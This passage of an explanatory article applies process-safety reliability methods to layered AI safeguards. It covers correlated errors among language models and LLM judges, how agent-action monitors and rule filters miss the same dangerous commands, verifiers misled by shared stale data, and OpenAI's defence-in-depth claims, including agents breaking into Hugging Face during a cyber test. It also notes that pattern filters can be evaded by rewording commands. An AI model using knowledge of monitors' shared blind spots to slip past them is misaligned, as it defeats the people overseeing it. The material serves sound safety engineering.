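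Adding work for an attacker protects less than having systems that fail independently. If a capable group needs six months to break each system, it needs a year to break both, and a group that can spend a year may well succeed. Multiplying the probabilities of breaking each system would underestimate the chance of breaking both, because the group's skill and patience affect both attempts.

The Triton case supports separating access more clearly than it supports buying from two suppliers. The route that investigators describe ran through a faulty firewall and an engineering workstation, and a second brand of controller behind the same firewall would also have been exposed. Using a second brand does not imply a separate network, because Triconex controllers have communication modules for Foxboro and Honeywell control systems. A plant can also buy its control and safety systems from one supplier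 and give them separate controllers, networks, engineering computers and accounts. This removes the easiest shared routes, although a flaw in software common to both products would remain.

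## Shared errors among AI models

AI models from different companies can have much of their training in common, just as control and safety systems from different suppliers can contain the same software component. A developer who uses one company's model to check another's is relying on the two to make different mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These studies measure wrong answers to exam questions, logic problems and similar questions, so they show whether models tend to err together but not how often any safeguard would fail to stop something dangerous.

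### Why separately built models may err alike

Overlapping training data is the most obvious coupling factor. Developers train language models on large parts of the public internet, so a mistake repeated on many websites can end up in all of them. Models can also come to share errors more directly, when one is trained on another's outputs. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an existing model to label examples for a new one, which may then reproduce the older model's mistakes.

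Two products can also share a base model. Companies adapt openly released models through further training, called fine-tuning, and any fault in the original that fine-tuning does not correct remains in every version. Similar designs and training methods might cause shared errors even without shared data. Most language models use the same basic design, the transformer, and many developers fine-tune with human ratings, which may reward the same habits in each model.

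Shared errors may also come from the questions. Some may be hard for every model, which causes real shared failures, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of why separate programming teams fail on the same inputs. Others have a wrong answer key, so several models are marked wrong together when all of them are right, and their errors look more dependent than they are.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

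Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and HuggingFace's Open LLM Leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the answers matched on questions both got wrong. They used a regression to estimate how this rate varied with the models' characteristics.

| | Helm | Open LLM Leaderboard |
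|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Match rate if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Average match rate | 60% | 42% |
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same architecture | No data | +7.6 points |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +5.5 points | +1.4 points |
| Both models more accurate by one standard deviation | +13.6 points | +5.0 points |

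The effects are not strictly comparable, because company and architecture are yes-or-no variables, while accuracy is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the tested models vary. On Helm, accuracy clearly matters more than a shared company. On the other leaderboard, a shared company raises the match rate slightly more than a one-standard-deviation gain in both models' accuracy does.

A few pairs almost always agreed when both models were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the models. A buyer who chose these two because they came from different companies would have gained almost no diversity.

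The random match rate is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two models with no common training would then match on 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the questions that both got wrong. Part of the gap between 33% and 60% may therefore come from how people write multiple-choice questions.

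The match rate is also of little use for safeguards that only allow or block. Two such safeguards always give the same verdict when both are wrong, so the useful measure is how often both are wrong. Other averages from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this for Helm. A typical pair of models from different companies gives the same answer to 69% of all questions, and the same wrong answer to 24% of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. Together with the 60% match rate, these figures imply that each model is wrong on about 29% of questions and both are wrong on about 16%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 8%, so phi is roughly 0.4.

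Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who rank the same applicants and interview the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so this measures agreement between models rather than shared error. But it shows that when models make similar decisions, multiplying their individual rejection rates can greatly underestimate how often they all reject the same applicant.

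### How many independent votes a panel contains

An LLM judge is a language model that gives a verdict on an output or a proposed action. Developers sometimes combine several judges and take the majority verdict, expecting the other judges to outvote one judge's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

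The average phi between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes with a formula from survey statistics. Averaging k independent votes divides their variance by k. If every pair of votes has a correlation of phi, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1) × phi. The panel is therefore as informative as this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × phi)

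For nine judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Five judges give 1.95 effective votes, so the last four add an average of only about 0.2 each. Adding more judges cannot raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new ones are less correlated with the rest.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. On three other benchmarks, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Earlier work by Verga and others found that panels outperform single judges, but Kohli points out that this work compared panels with their average member. Both findings can be true because a panel helps someone who doesn't know which judge is best, but adding weaker judges to a good one can make the verdicts less accurate.

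Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by a statistical model of each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. A method that used the correlations directly closed 21% of it on one benchmark but did worse than simple majority voting on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average phi to 0.456.

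Unlike a majority vote, layered safeguards fail only if every layer fails. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Multiplying their individual error rates, which range from 28% to 36%, predicts about 0.04 such items. Together, the nine judges reduced risk by a factor of about 20, compared with 3.5 for the best judge alone and about 25,000 if their errors were independent.

Treating the effective number of votes as a number of independent layers can overstate the risk reduction. Suppose two safeguards each have a PFD of 0.01, and the phi between their failures is 0.39. The formula gives 1.44 effective votes, and 1.44 independent layers would give a risk reduction factor of about 750. The actual factor, from the identity for joint failure, is about 250.

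### Hard questions and human disagreement

Kohli also tested whether the judges erred together because some items were hard. He sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. The average phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060. If difficulty explained the dependence, most of it would have remained after the shuffling.

This result rules out human disagreement as the main cause, but models may struggle with items that people find easy. The shuffling test cannot distinguish this difficulty from a shared gap in training.

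Some of the judges' shared "errors" may also be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Simulated panels of human annotators had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the benchmark, although that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

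### Capability and similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure called CAPA that allows for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. It then divides the result by the largest possible excess:

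CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1²/3 = 81.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also captures differences in confidence.

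Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, which matches the accuracy effect on both leaderboards. One explanation is that developers are converging on the same data and methods. Another is that better models make fewer ordinary errors, so hard or faulty questions make up a larger share of the errors that remain. If 3% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, those questions account for a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that fails on 30% of questions, but half for a model that fails on 6%.

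Similarity also affects how a judge scores other models. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen when a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is checking and so marks the wrong answer as right.

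### Which causes have been tested

Most of the evidence describes which models err together but not why. None of these studies trained models on different data and then measured the change in shared errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Part of that correlation comes from the measure, which subtracts the same outcome from each forecast. Two forecasters who gave every event a probability close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if their small deviations from 50% were unrelated. The paper suggests that overlapping data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture may explain the correlated errors, but does not test these explanations.

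| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Overlapping training data | Plausible, but no direct test in these studies |
| Training on another model's outputs | Goel and colleagues measured how much a student model gained from such training, which does not show whether it copied the teacher's errors |
| Common base model | Kim and colleagues found more matching errors among models with the same architecture |
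| Similar training methods | No direct test in these studies |
| Hard questions | Kohli found that human disagreement explained only a small part of the correlation |
| Faulty questions or answer formats | Direct checks found some effect |

Architecture is an imperfect proxy for a common base model. The leaderboard gives the same architecture label to Meta's Llama models and Falcon3 models from another developer. The 7.6-point effect therefore covers both models that began as copies of each other and models that only use the same type of code.

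Checks for faulty questions give mixed results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested estimates of unknown quantities and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models, which makes 30 models equivalent to only 1.65 independent votes. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so wrong answer keys were not the main cause. A preference for certain answer letters cannot explain the result either, because the models gave numbers instead of choosing from a list.

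A model's preference for certain answer letters can matter in multiple-choice tests. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern stayed with the answer letter when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on one small model. Most of the remaining structure came from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. Researchers who find correlated errors in a multiple-choice test should therefore repeat the test with the options reordered before attributing the errors to shared knowledge.

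### Predicting which models fail together

Vendors rarely disclose enough about training for a customer to compare two models directly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to infer differences between models from their ordinary outputs. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used a compression program to measure how similar the texts were.

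Compression shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take less space compressed together than separately. If two responses compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 180 bytes together, their distance is (180 − 100) / 120, or 0.67. The researchers repeated the calculation after scrambling the order of the bytes in each response, and used the result to remove differences that came only from how often each character appeared. The remaining differences reflected how the models arranged their text.

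Tieman and Markou then compared these distances with shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. To calculate the chance rate for each pair, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was, which addresses the weakness of a random match rate. The chance rate did not adjust for some questions being harder than others.

Models whose text patterns differed more tended to share fewer failures. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four. Differences in meaning alone did not predict fewer shared failures, so two models whose answers differ in meaning may still fail on the same questions.

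A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank, too little to predict how a particular pair will behave. Even the most different fifth of pairs shared more wrong answers than expected by chance. Their average excess score was 0.086, compared with 0.167 for the most similar fifth. The measure could help a developer choose which pairs to test first. Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing models this way would make a combined system more reliable.

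### When models agree on a wrong answer

Agreement among judges is weaker evidence that they are right when their errors are correlated. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they all agreed on.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined agreement first within one model and then across two providers. For 77% of the entries in a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of repeated attempts. Almost half of those consistent answers were wrong. Asking the same model again can show whether its answer is stable, but it does not add an independent check.

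Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. This comparison across providers covered only 46 questions.

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

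The chance rates allow for each model's preference for certain answer letters. All three comparisons point in the same direction, but they cover overlapping questions, and a few different answers would change the percentages considerably. All four models got six questions wrong. On one of these, every model chose D while the answer key listed B, so the key may be wrong. Ding calls the comparison exploratory, and it is best read as support for the larger studies.

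### What a different vendor buys

Using a second vendor reduced shared errors slightly in most of these comparisons. In Kohli's panel, phi averaged 0.436 for two models from the same family and 0.389 for two from different families. If each judge is wrong on 32.5% of items, two from the same family are both wrong on about 20.1%, two from different families on about 19.1%, and two independent judges on 10.6%. Changing vendors closes about a tenth of the gap between same-family and independent judges, though this estimate rests on only two same-family pairs. On a separate test of preferences between answers, the difference in phi was larger, at 0.109.

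Models from different companies can be more correlated than models from the same company. The three most correlated pairs in the panel were all cross-company, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Having fewer judges explains part of the fall, but the remaining judges were also more correlated, with an average phi of about 0.44. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports no distinguishable difference between same-family pairs and other pairs when small models estimate quantities.

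A second vendor can still protect against causes of failure that benchmarks do not measure, such as a faulty update, a service outage or a stolen account at one company. But the two models may share an access route, just as control and safety systems may sit behind the same firewall. Tieman and Markou, for example, reached 29 of their 38 models through one intermediary, OpenRouter.

Different vendor names are therefore a reason to investigate whether two models are independent, but they do not show that the models are. A developer can ask whether the models share a base or were trained on each other's outputs, but the answers will not reveal every shared weakness. It is more useful to measure how often both models fail on the same demands that the safeguards must handle. That rate could be higher or lower than on these benchmarks, because a dangerous request may be worded to deceive a model,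 whereas an exam question usually is not.

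## Measured dependence in stacks of AI safeguards

Exam-style benchmarks show that AI models tend to make the same mistakes, but a developer who wants credit for two safeguards needs to know how often both miss the same dangerous demand. Yang (2026) measured this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* for safeguards that check the actions of AI agents. These agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands. An agent can delete a database or publish a password in one step, so developers often put a rule filter and one or more LLM judges between the agent and the system it controls.

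### One rule layer and four judges

Yang tested the safeguards on 1,119 written examples of agent actions. The 560 examples labelled "block" are the demands. A safeguard misses a demand if it lets the action run, and a stack misses a demand only if every safeguard in it does.

The rule layer compares the text of an action with 174 patterns and uses no AI model. The four judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because many descriptions revealed the threat.

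| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The rule layer and Opus shared about as many misses as multiplying their miss rates predicts, while the two judges shared nearly five times as many as predicted. All six pairs of judges shared significantly more misses than independent safeguards would, but none of the four pairs combining the rule layer with a judge did. The median phi was 0.34 for the judge pairs and close to zero for the rule pairs.

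Changing vendor did little to reduce the overlap in misses. Yang also ran a DeepSeek model as a judge on two of the three sets of actions. Its misses overlapped with those of the GPT and Claude judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with one another.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

The ratio of observed to predicted joint misses is hard to compare between studies because, for a given phi, the ratio rises as individual safeguards improve. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a three-agent triage system with a ratio of 3.53 and a phi of 0.61. Haiku and Opus have a higher ratio, 4.7, but a lower phi, 0.43.

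Yang instead asks how many independent layers would miss as often as the stack does. If k independent layers each miss a fraction g of demands, all of them miss a fraction g to the power k. Taking logarithms recovers the number of layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and for the two judges it is 0.105:

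Rule layer and Opus: ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06

Haiku and Opus: ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32

The rule layer and Opus together are therefore equivalent to about two independent layers, and the two judges to about one and a third. Adding Sonnet as a third judge caught only three of the 29 cases that both had missed, which raises the judges' equivalent to 1.47 independent layers. This measure is based on how often every judge fails together, whereas the effective votes in Kohli's nine-judge study describe how precise an average verdict is.

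A pair can have a count close to two without being independent. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. If it caught nothing that Opus missed, it would be useless as a backup, but the pair would still score 1.87 because the blocklist's high miss rate raises the geometric mean. Yang therefore reports each pair's lowest possible count beside its actual count. This minimum is 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus and 1.00 for Haiku and Opus, so these two pairs' counts are easy to interpret.

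### The second judge as a redundant channel

Yang's counts also yield process-safety figures that the paper does not calculate. Opus alone has a PFD of 0.105 and a risk reduction factor of 9.5. Adding Haiku raises the factor to 19, compared with 90 if the two were independent. Adding the rule layer instead of Haiku raises it to 80.

Haiku missed 59 dangerous actions, and Opus also missed 29 (49%) of them. The rule layer missed 7 (12%) of the 59 that Opus missed, close to its miss rate on all 560 actions. Adding a second judge therefore roughly halves the risk left by the first, while adding the rule layer cuts it to about an eighth.

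The 49% resembles a beta factor because both give the share of one channel's failures that its partner shares. An independent judge with the same miss rate would still miss about six of the 59 by chance, and correcting for this overlap gives the phi of 0.43. Both figures are far above the 10% that Annex D of IEC 61508-6 allows for a pair of field devices. They are also above the highest value the SINTEF researchers suggested, which was 20% for fire dampers.

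The resemblance does not make it safe to use 0.43 in the beta-factor formula. The formula fits a judge as poorly as it fits software, because the weaknesses of both are present from the start.

Beta is also meant for channels that fail equally often, but Opus missed 59 actions and Sonnet missed 95. The 49 actions they both missed make up 83% of Opus's misses but only 52% of Sonnet's, so no single fraction describes both. Finally, the 49% depends on the mix of test actions. Adding 500 blatantly dangerous commands that both judges catch would leave it unchanged but cut both PFDs almost in half, while adding subtle ones could change all three figures. An attacker acts as a common cause and would choose the mix deliberately.

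### Why a better layer can leave the stack unchanged

Developers usually report how well a safeguard performs alone. To measure what a safeguard adds to an existing stack, Yang used three judges as the stack and counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but the new safeguard caught. The totals below sum the results for all four possible trios of judges and count a referral to a human as a miss.

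| Safeguard added | Miss rate alone | Extra actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but combining the improved layer with any three of the four judges let through the same actions as before. Almost all the newly caught actions came from one set, and each of the four judges had already caught all of those. Similarly, improving a plant's alarm adds no protection if the alarm improves only on demands that the relief valve always handles.

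The improvement made the rule layer look less independent because it removed misses that no judge shared, which left the shared misses as a larger fraction of the rest. On the set where the new rules had the most effect, the count for the rule layer and one judge fell from 2.03 to 1.81, although no additional dangerous action got through. A developer who tried only to maximise the count would therefore reject the new rules.

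An independent layer also adds little protection if it misses too much. On that same set, which covers cloud accounts, software builds and similar subjects, the original rule layer missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate would stop only about half of the dangerous actions that a judge lets through.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, found a similar gap in a different setting, where language models infer what their teammates want in cooperative tasks. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three copies of the same model all misread a teammate fell only from 16% to 9%, though it would have fallen to 0.15% if the errors were independent. When one copy erred, both others also erred about half the time for the weaker model and about 80% of the time for the stronger one. These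 models were not acting as safeguards, but the result suggests that upgrading every copy of a judge could improve each judge's PFD much more than the stack's.

### Referrals to a human

Each safeguard could also return "review", which passes the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, the other judges for 2 to 17 each, and the rule layer for 3. Yang had no data on what human reviewers would decide, so scored every result twice.

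GPT-5.5 missed 8 actions (1.4%) if referrals count as catches and 55 (9.8%) if they count as misses. It was by far the best judge under the first rule, but only slightly better than Opus under the second. Changing the scoring rule reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time, counting referrals as catches favoured the judge that referred most often. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges missed, but 8 of those were referrals.

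Process engineers have the same problem with operator alarms. If a reviewer stopped 90% of the referred actions, GPT-5.5 and the reviewer together would miss about 12.7 of the 560, a risk reduction factor of 44. The factor would be 70 with a perfect reviewer and 10 with none. The 90% is an assumption and may be too high, because the judge refers doubtful cases, and a busy reviewer may also be unsure about them.

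A rule layer paired with a judge is worth more than a pair of judges under either scoring rule, though the size of the gap changes. When referrals count as misses, pairs of judges are worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rule layer with a judge is worth 1.86 to 2.09. When referrals count as catches, pairs of judges are worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, and the rule layer with a judge is worth 1.80 to 2.13.

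### How far the result extends

The evidence that judges share misses is stronger than the evidence that the rule layer is independent of them. The rule layer and Opus had only seven joint misses, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 2.6% for their joint miss rate. Their combined risk reduction factor could therefore be anywhere from about 39 to 200. Yang set a limit in advance on how much dependence a pair could have and still count as independent, and no pair containing the rule layer passed that test. Yang therefore claims only to have detected no dependence between the rule layer and the judges.

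The study is a preprint by one author, who also wrote the reports that introduced the rule layer and the test actions. The project team had added rules to the layer after some of those actions exposed gaps, which probably lowered its measured miss rate. All the actions are written examples, and nobody adapted them to get past the safeguards. An attacker who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them, so the near-zero correlation offers no assurance against deliberate evasion.

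Yang also ran the rule layer and the Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from another research team, and the contrast was weaker. The rule layer missed 431 of them, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. The results below are on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (independence), with referrals counted as misses.

| Pairs | Yang's test actions | Outside dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 0.86 to 1.10 | 0.43 to 0.49 |
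| Two judges | 0.08 to 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

Dependence was still weaker between the rule layer and the judges than among the judges themselves, but the rule layer was only about halfway to independence. A developer could not assume that multiplying the failure rates of a rule filter and a judge would give their joint failure rate on a new kind of demand.

Miss rates also varied between model versions. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches, and usually the only sign was the model name recorded with each call. In a repeat with fixed versions, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95 in the main test. The difference between rule pairs and judge pairs persisted throughout. A PFD measured for one version of a judge may therefore not apply to the version that answers next month, even if the pattern of dependence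 still holds.

### Hard cases or a shared mechanism

Two judges may miss the same action because they reason alike or were trained alike, or because the action is hard for any judge to recognise. Eckhardt and Lee showed that such difficulty is enough to make separately written programs fail together. Adding a judge with different training might correct a shared blind spot, but it would not help with actions that are hard for every judge.

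In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven layered safeguards under attack. They found that the safeguards did not fail independently, but that no pair's failures were measurably more correlated than the results of repeated attacks on an unprotected model. Both studies then estimated how much of the shared failure is explained by the difficulty of the cases.

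| Study | Measure of difficulty | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | Misses by the two judges outside the pair | 54% or 62%, depending on how referrals count |
| Yang | The same, plus misses by the rule layer | 32% or 48% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Success rate of each case with no safeguard | 71% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Fitted statistical model | 83% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Success rate, on a second protected model | 34% |
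| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Success rate, in a second test | 48% |

The estimates range from about a third to more than four-fifths, and they vary within each study with the measure or the conditions. Yang's estimate falls when the rule layer's misses count towards the difficulty score, because those misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a judge. Kohli's nine-judge study measured difficulty by disagreement among people and found that it explained only a small part of the correlation.

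Part of the problem is that scoring difficulty by the other judges' misses counts a shared gap in training as a hard case. Yang tested directly for one shared mechanism by checking whether disguised or encoded commands defeated two judges at once more often than plain ones. Such commands did so less often, although very few joint misses involved them. Yang concludes that the data cannot separate the two causes, and the spread of estimates supports that.

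The cause of the overlap makes no difference to a credit calculation, because Haiku and Opus together let through 5.2% of the dangerous actions either way. The split between judges and rules suggests that an action that is hard for a judge, such as one with an innocent-looking purpose, can still contain text that a rule's pattern matches. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts this for methods whose hard demands have little in common. The outside dataset is a warning that the two sets of hard demands can also overlap.

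### Different models, the same false evidence

Yang's judges needed only the text of the action, but other checks depend on facts about a changing system, such as whether anyone still uses a database. If the source of those facts is wrong, models that share only that source can all approve the same mistake.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a proposal to delete a copy of a database. Three AI reviewers vote on it, and two approvals are enough. A monitoring service reports no active queries when there are three. If all three reviewers read that report, a correct reading of it leads each of them to the wrong answer. If two of them instead look at network traffic and at the database's own status, they can outvote the one with the false report.

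He and Yu propose finding the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve an action. If a group of five requires three approvals and three of its reviewers rely on the same stale data feed, the number is one, no matter how many companies built the models. In IEC 61508 terms, the group has a fault tolerance of zero. Adding two more reviewers while still requiring three approvals cannot raise the number, because the three that share the feed can still approve the action by themselves.

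Whether two reviewers count as independent depends on how far back the analyst traces their data. Reviewers that query different services appear to need two separate faults to fail together, but one fault is enough if both services read the same database, just as one plugged tap can disable two pressure sensors that share it.

In He and Yu's simulation, groups of three reviewers that shared a faulty source approved 97.3% of unsafe actions when all three used the same model and 96.8% when each used a different one. Separate sources reduced the approval rate to 6.7%. These figures illustrate the argument but do not test it, because the simulation assumes that a shared fault misleads most reviewers whatever model they use. He and Yu have written 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them.

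Ordinary voting systems do not catch this kind of failure. Engineers design them to tolerate a limited number of members that crash, lie or break the rules, and assume that the rest check each proposal correctly. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that AI reviewers can follow every rule of the vote and still approve the same invalid change. If a system must tolerate one malicious reviewer, and tests show that up to three others may be wrong together, four approvals are not enough, because all of them could come from these reviewers. A conventional analysis would count only the malicious one. The paper outlines how to estimate the number that may be wrong together, but it is theoretical.

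Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested the effect with real models. Agents proposed changes to simulated computer systems, and two verifier models had to approve each change. The researchers varied whether the verifiers were the same model and whether they read the same source. Two different models that read the same source approved 62.9% of unsafe proposals. When one of them read an independent source instead, the pair approved 22.9%. Overall, using different sources reduced unsafe approvals by 40.9 percentage points, and using different models reduced them by 11.3.

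Most of the improvement came from letting one verifier see accurate data, and little came from having two votes. With the shared source, the stricter model alone approved 63.6% of unsafe proposals, and the other model's vote contributed almost nothing. With the independent source, the stricter model alone approved 25.4%, and the other model's vote reduced this only to 22.9%.

The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark, in which Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the shared source stale in many cases. Both verifiers were small models that often judged wrongly even with good data, and the strict one rejected 63% of safe proposals when it read the independent source. A separate check on questions about financial documents did not reproduce the effect. The experiment shows that shared evidence can matter more than shared models, but not how much more in general.

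An independent source can still be out of date by the time the action runs. In a further test on a working database, Zheng and colleagues changed the data after the verifiers had approved an action but before it took effect, which defeated every safeguard that relied on verifiers alone. A fixed rule inside the database, which rechecked all the conditions in the same operation, allowed no unsafe change in 216 trials. Such a rule works only where engineers can write every condition in a form the database can check. In the same test, a rule covering only some of the conditions did not prevent failures of the others.

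## How much credit layered AI safeguards could claim

A fixed database rule can enforce only conditions that engineers can write down. General-purpose models receive requests that no list of conditions covers, so developers stack several safeguards: trained refusals, classifiers, monitors, account restrictions and human review. OpenAI described several such stacks in 2026. It published failure rates for single layers, but its two launch posts for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released that September, give no failure rate for the whole stack.

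### What OpenAI claims for its layers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then described three "reinforcing" safeguards. Alignment makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful, monitoring detects attempts, and security measures limit what the model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this defence in depth, meaning that if one layer fails, others should prevent harm, limit it or alert staff.

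That is a claim of redundancy, not independence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for preventing misuse also appeals to defence in depth. Neither company needs independent layers to justify this approach, because a second layer helps if it catches anything the first misses. Only a numerical claim depends on how often the layers fail together.

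OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection of abuse as safeguards against misuse of Astra. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's 8.5% miss rate is treated as a PFD, the risk reduction factor is about 12 for one layer, on unusually hard demands. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states this one-layer limit explicitly for its own jailbreak tests, which ran without the production classifiers.

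OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that the layers fail independently. OpenAI's conclusion is therefore a judgement about the evidence as a whole, closer to the qualitative assessment in clause 9.4 of IEC 61511 than to a LOPA.

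OpenAI has begun to set out such judgements as safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The guidelines OpenAI published on 29 September cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

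OpenAI also believes, from retrospective tests, that its production safeguards at the time of the Hugging Face incident would have prevented the break-in. This is useful evidence about a combined stack, but it concerns one past event. If a safeguard handles one randomly chosen demand correctly, the 90% upper bound on its PFD is 0.9. Replaying the same incident many times would measure only how reliably the stack handles that incident.

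### Stages that must all work

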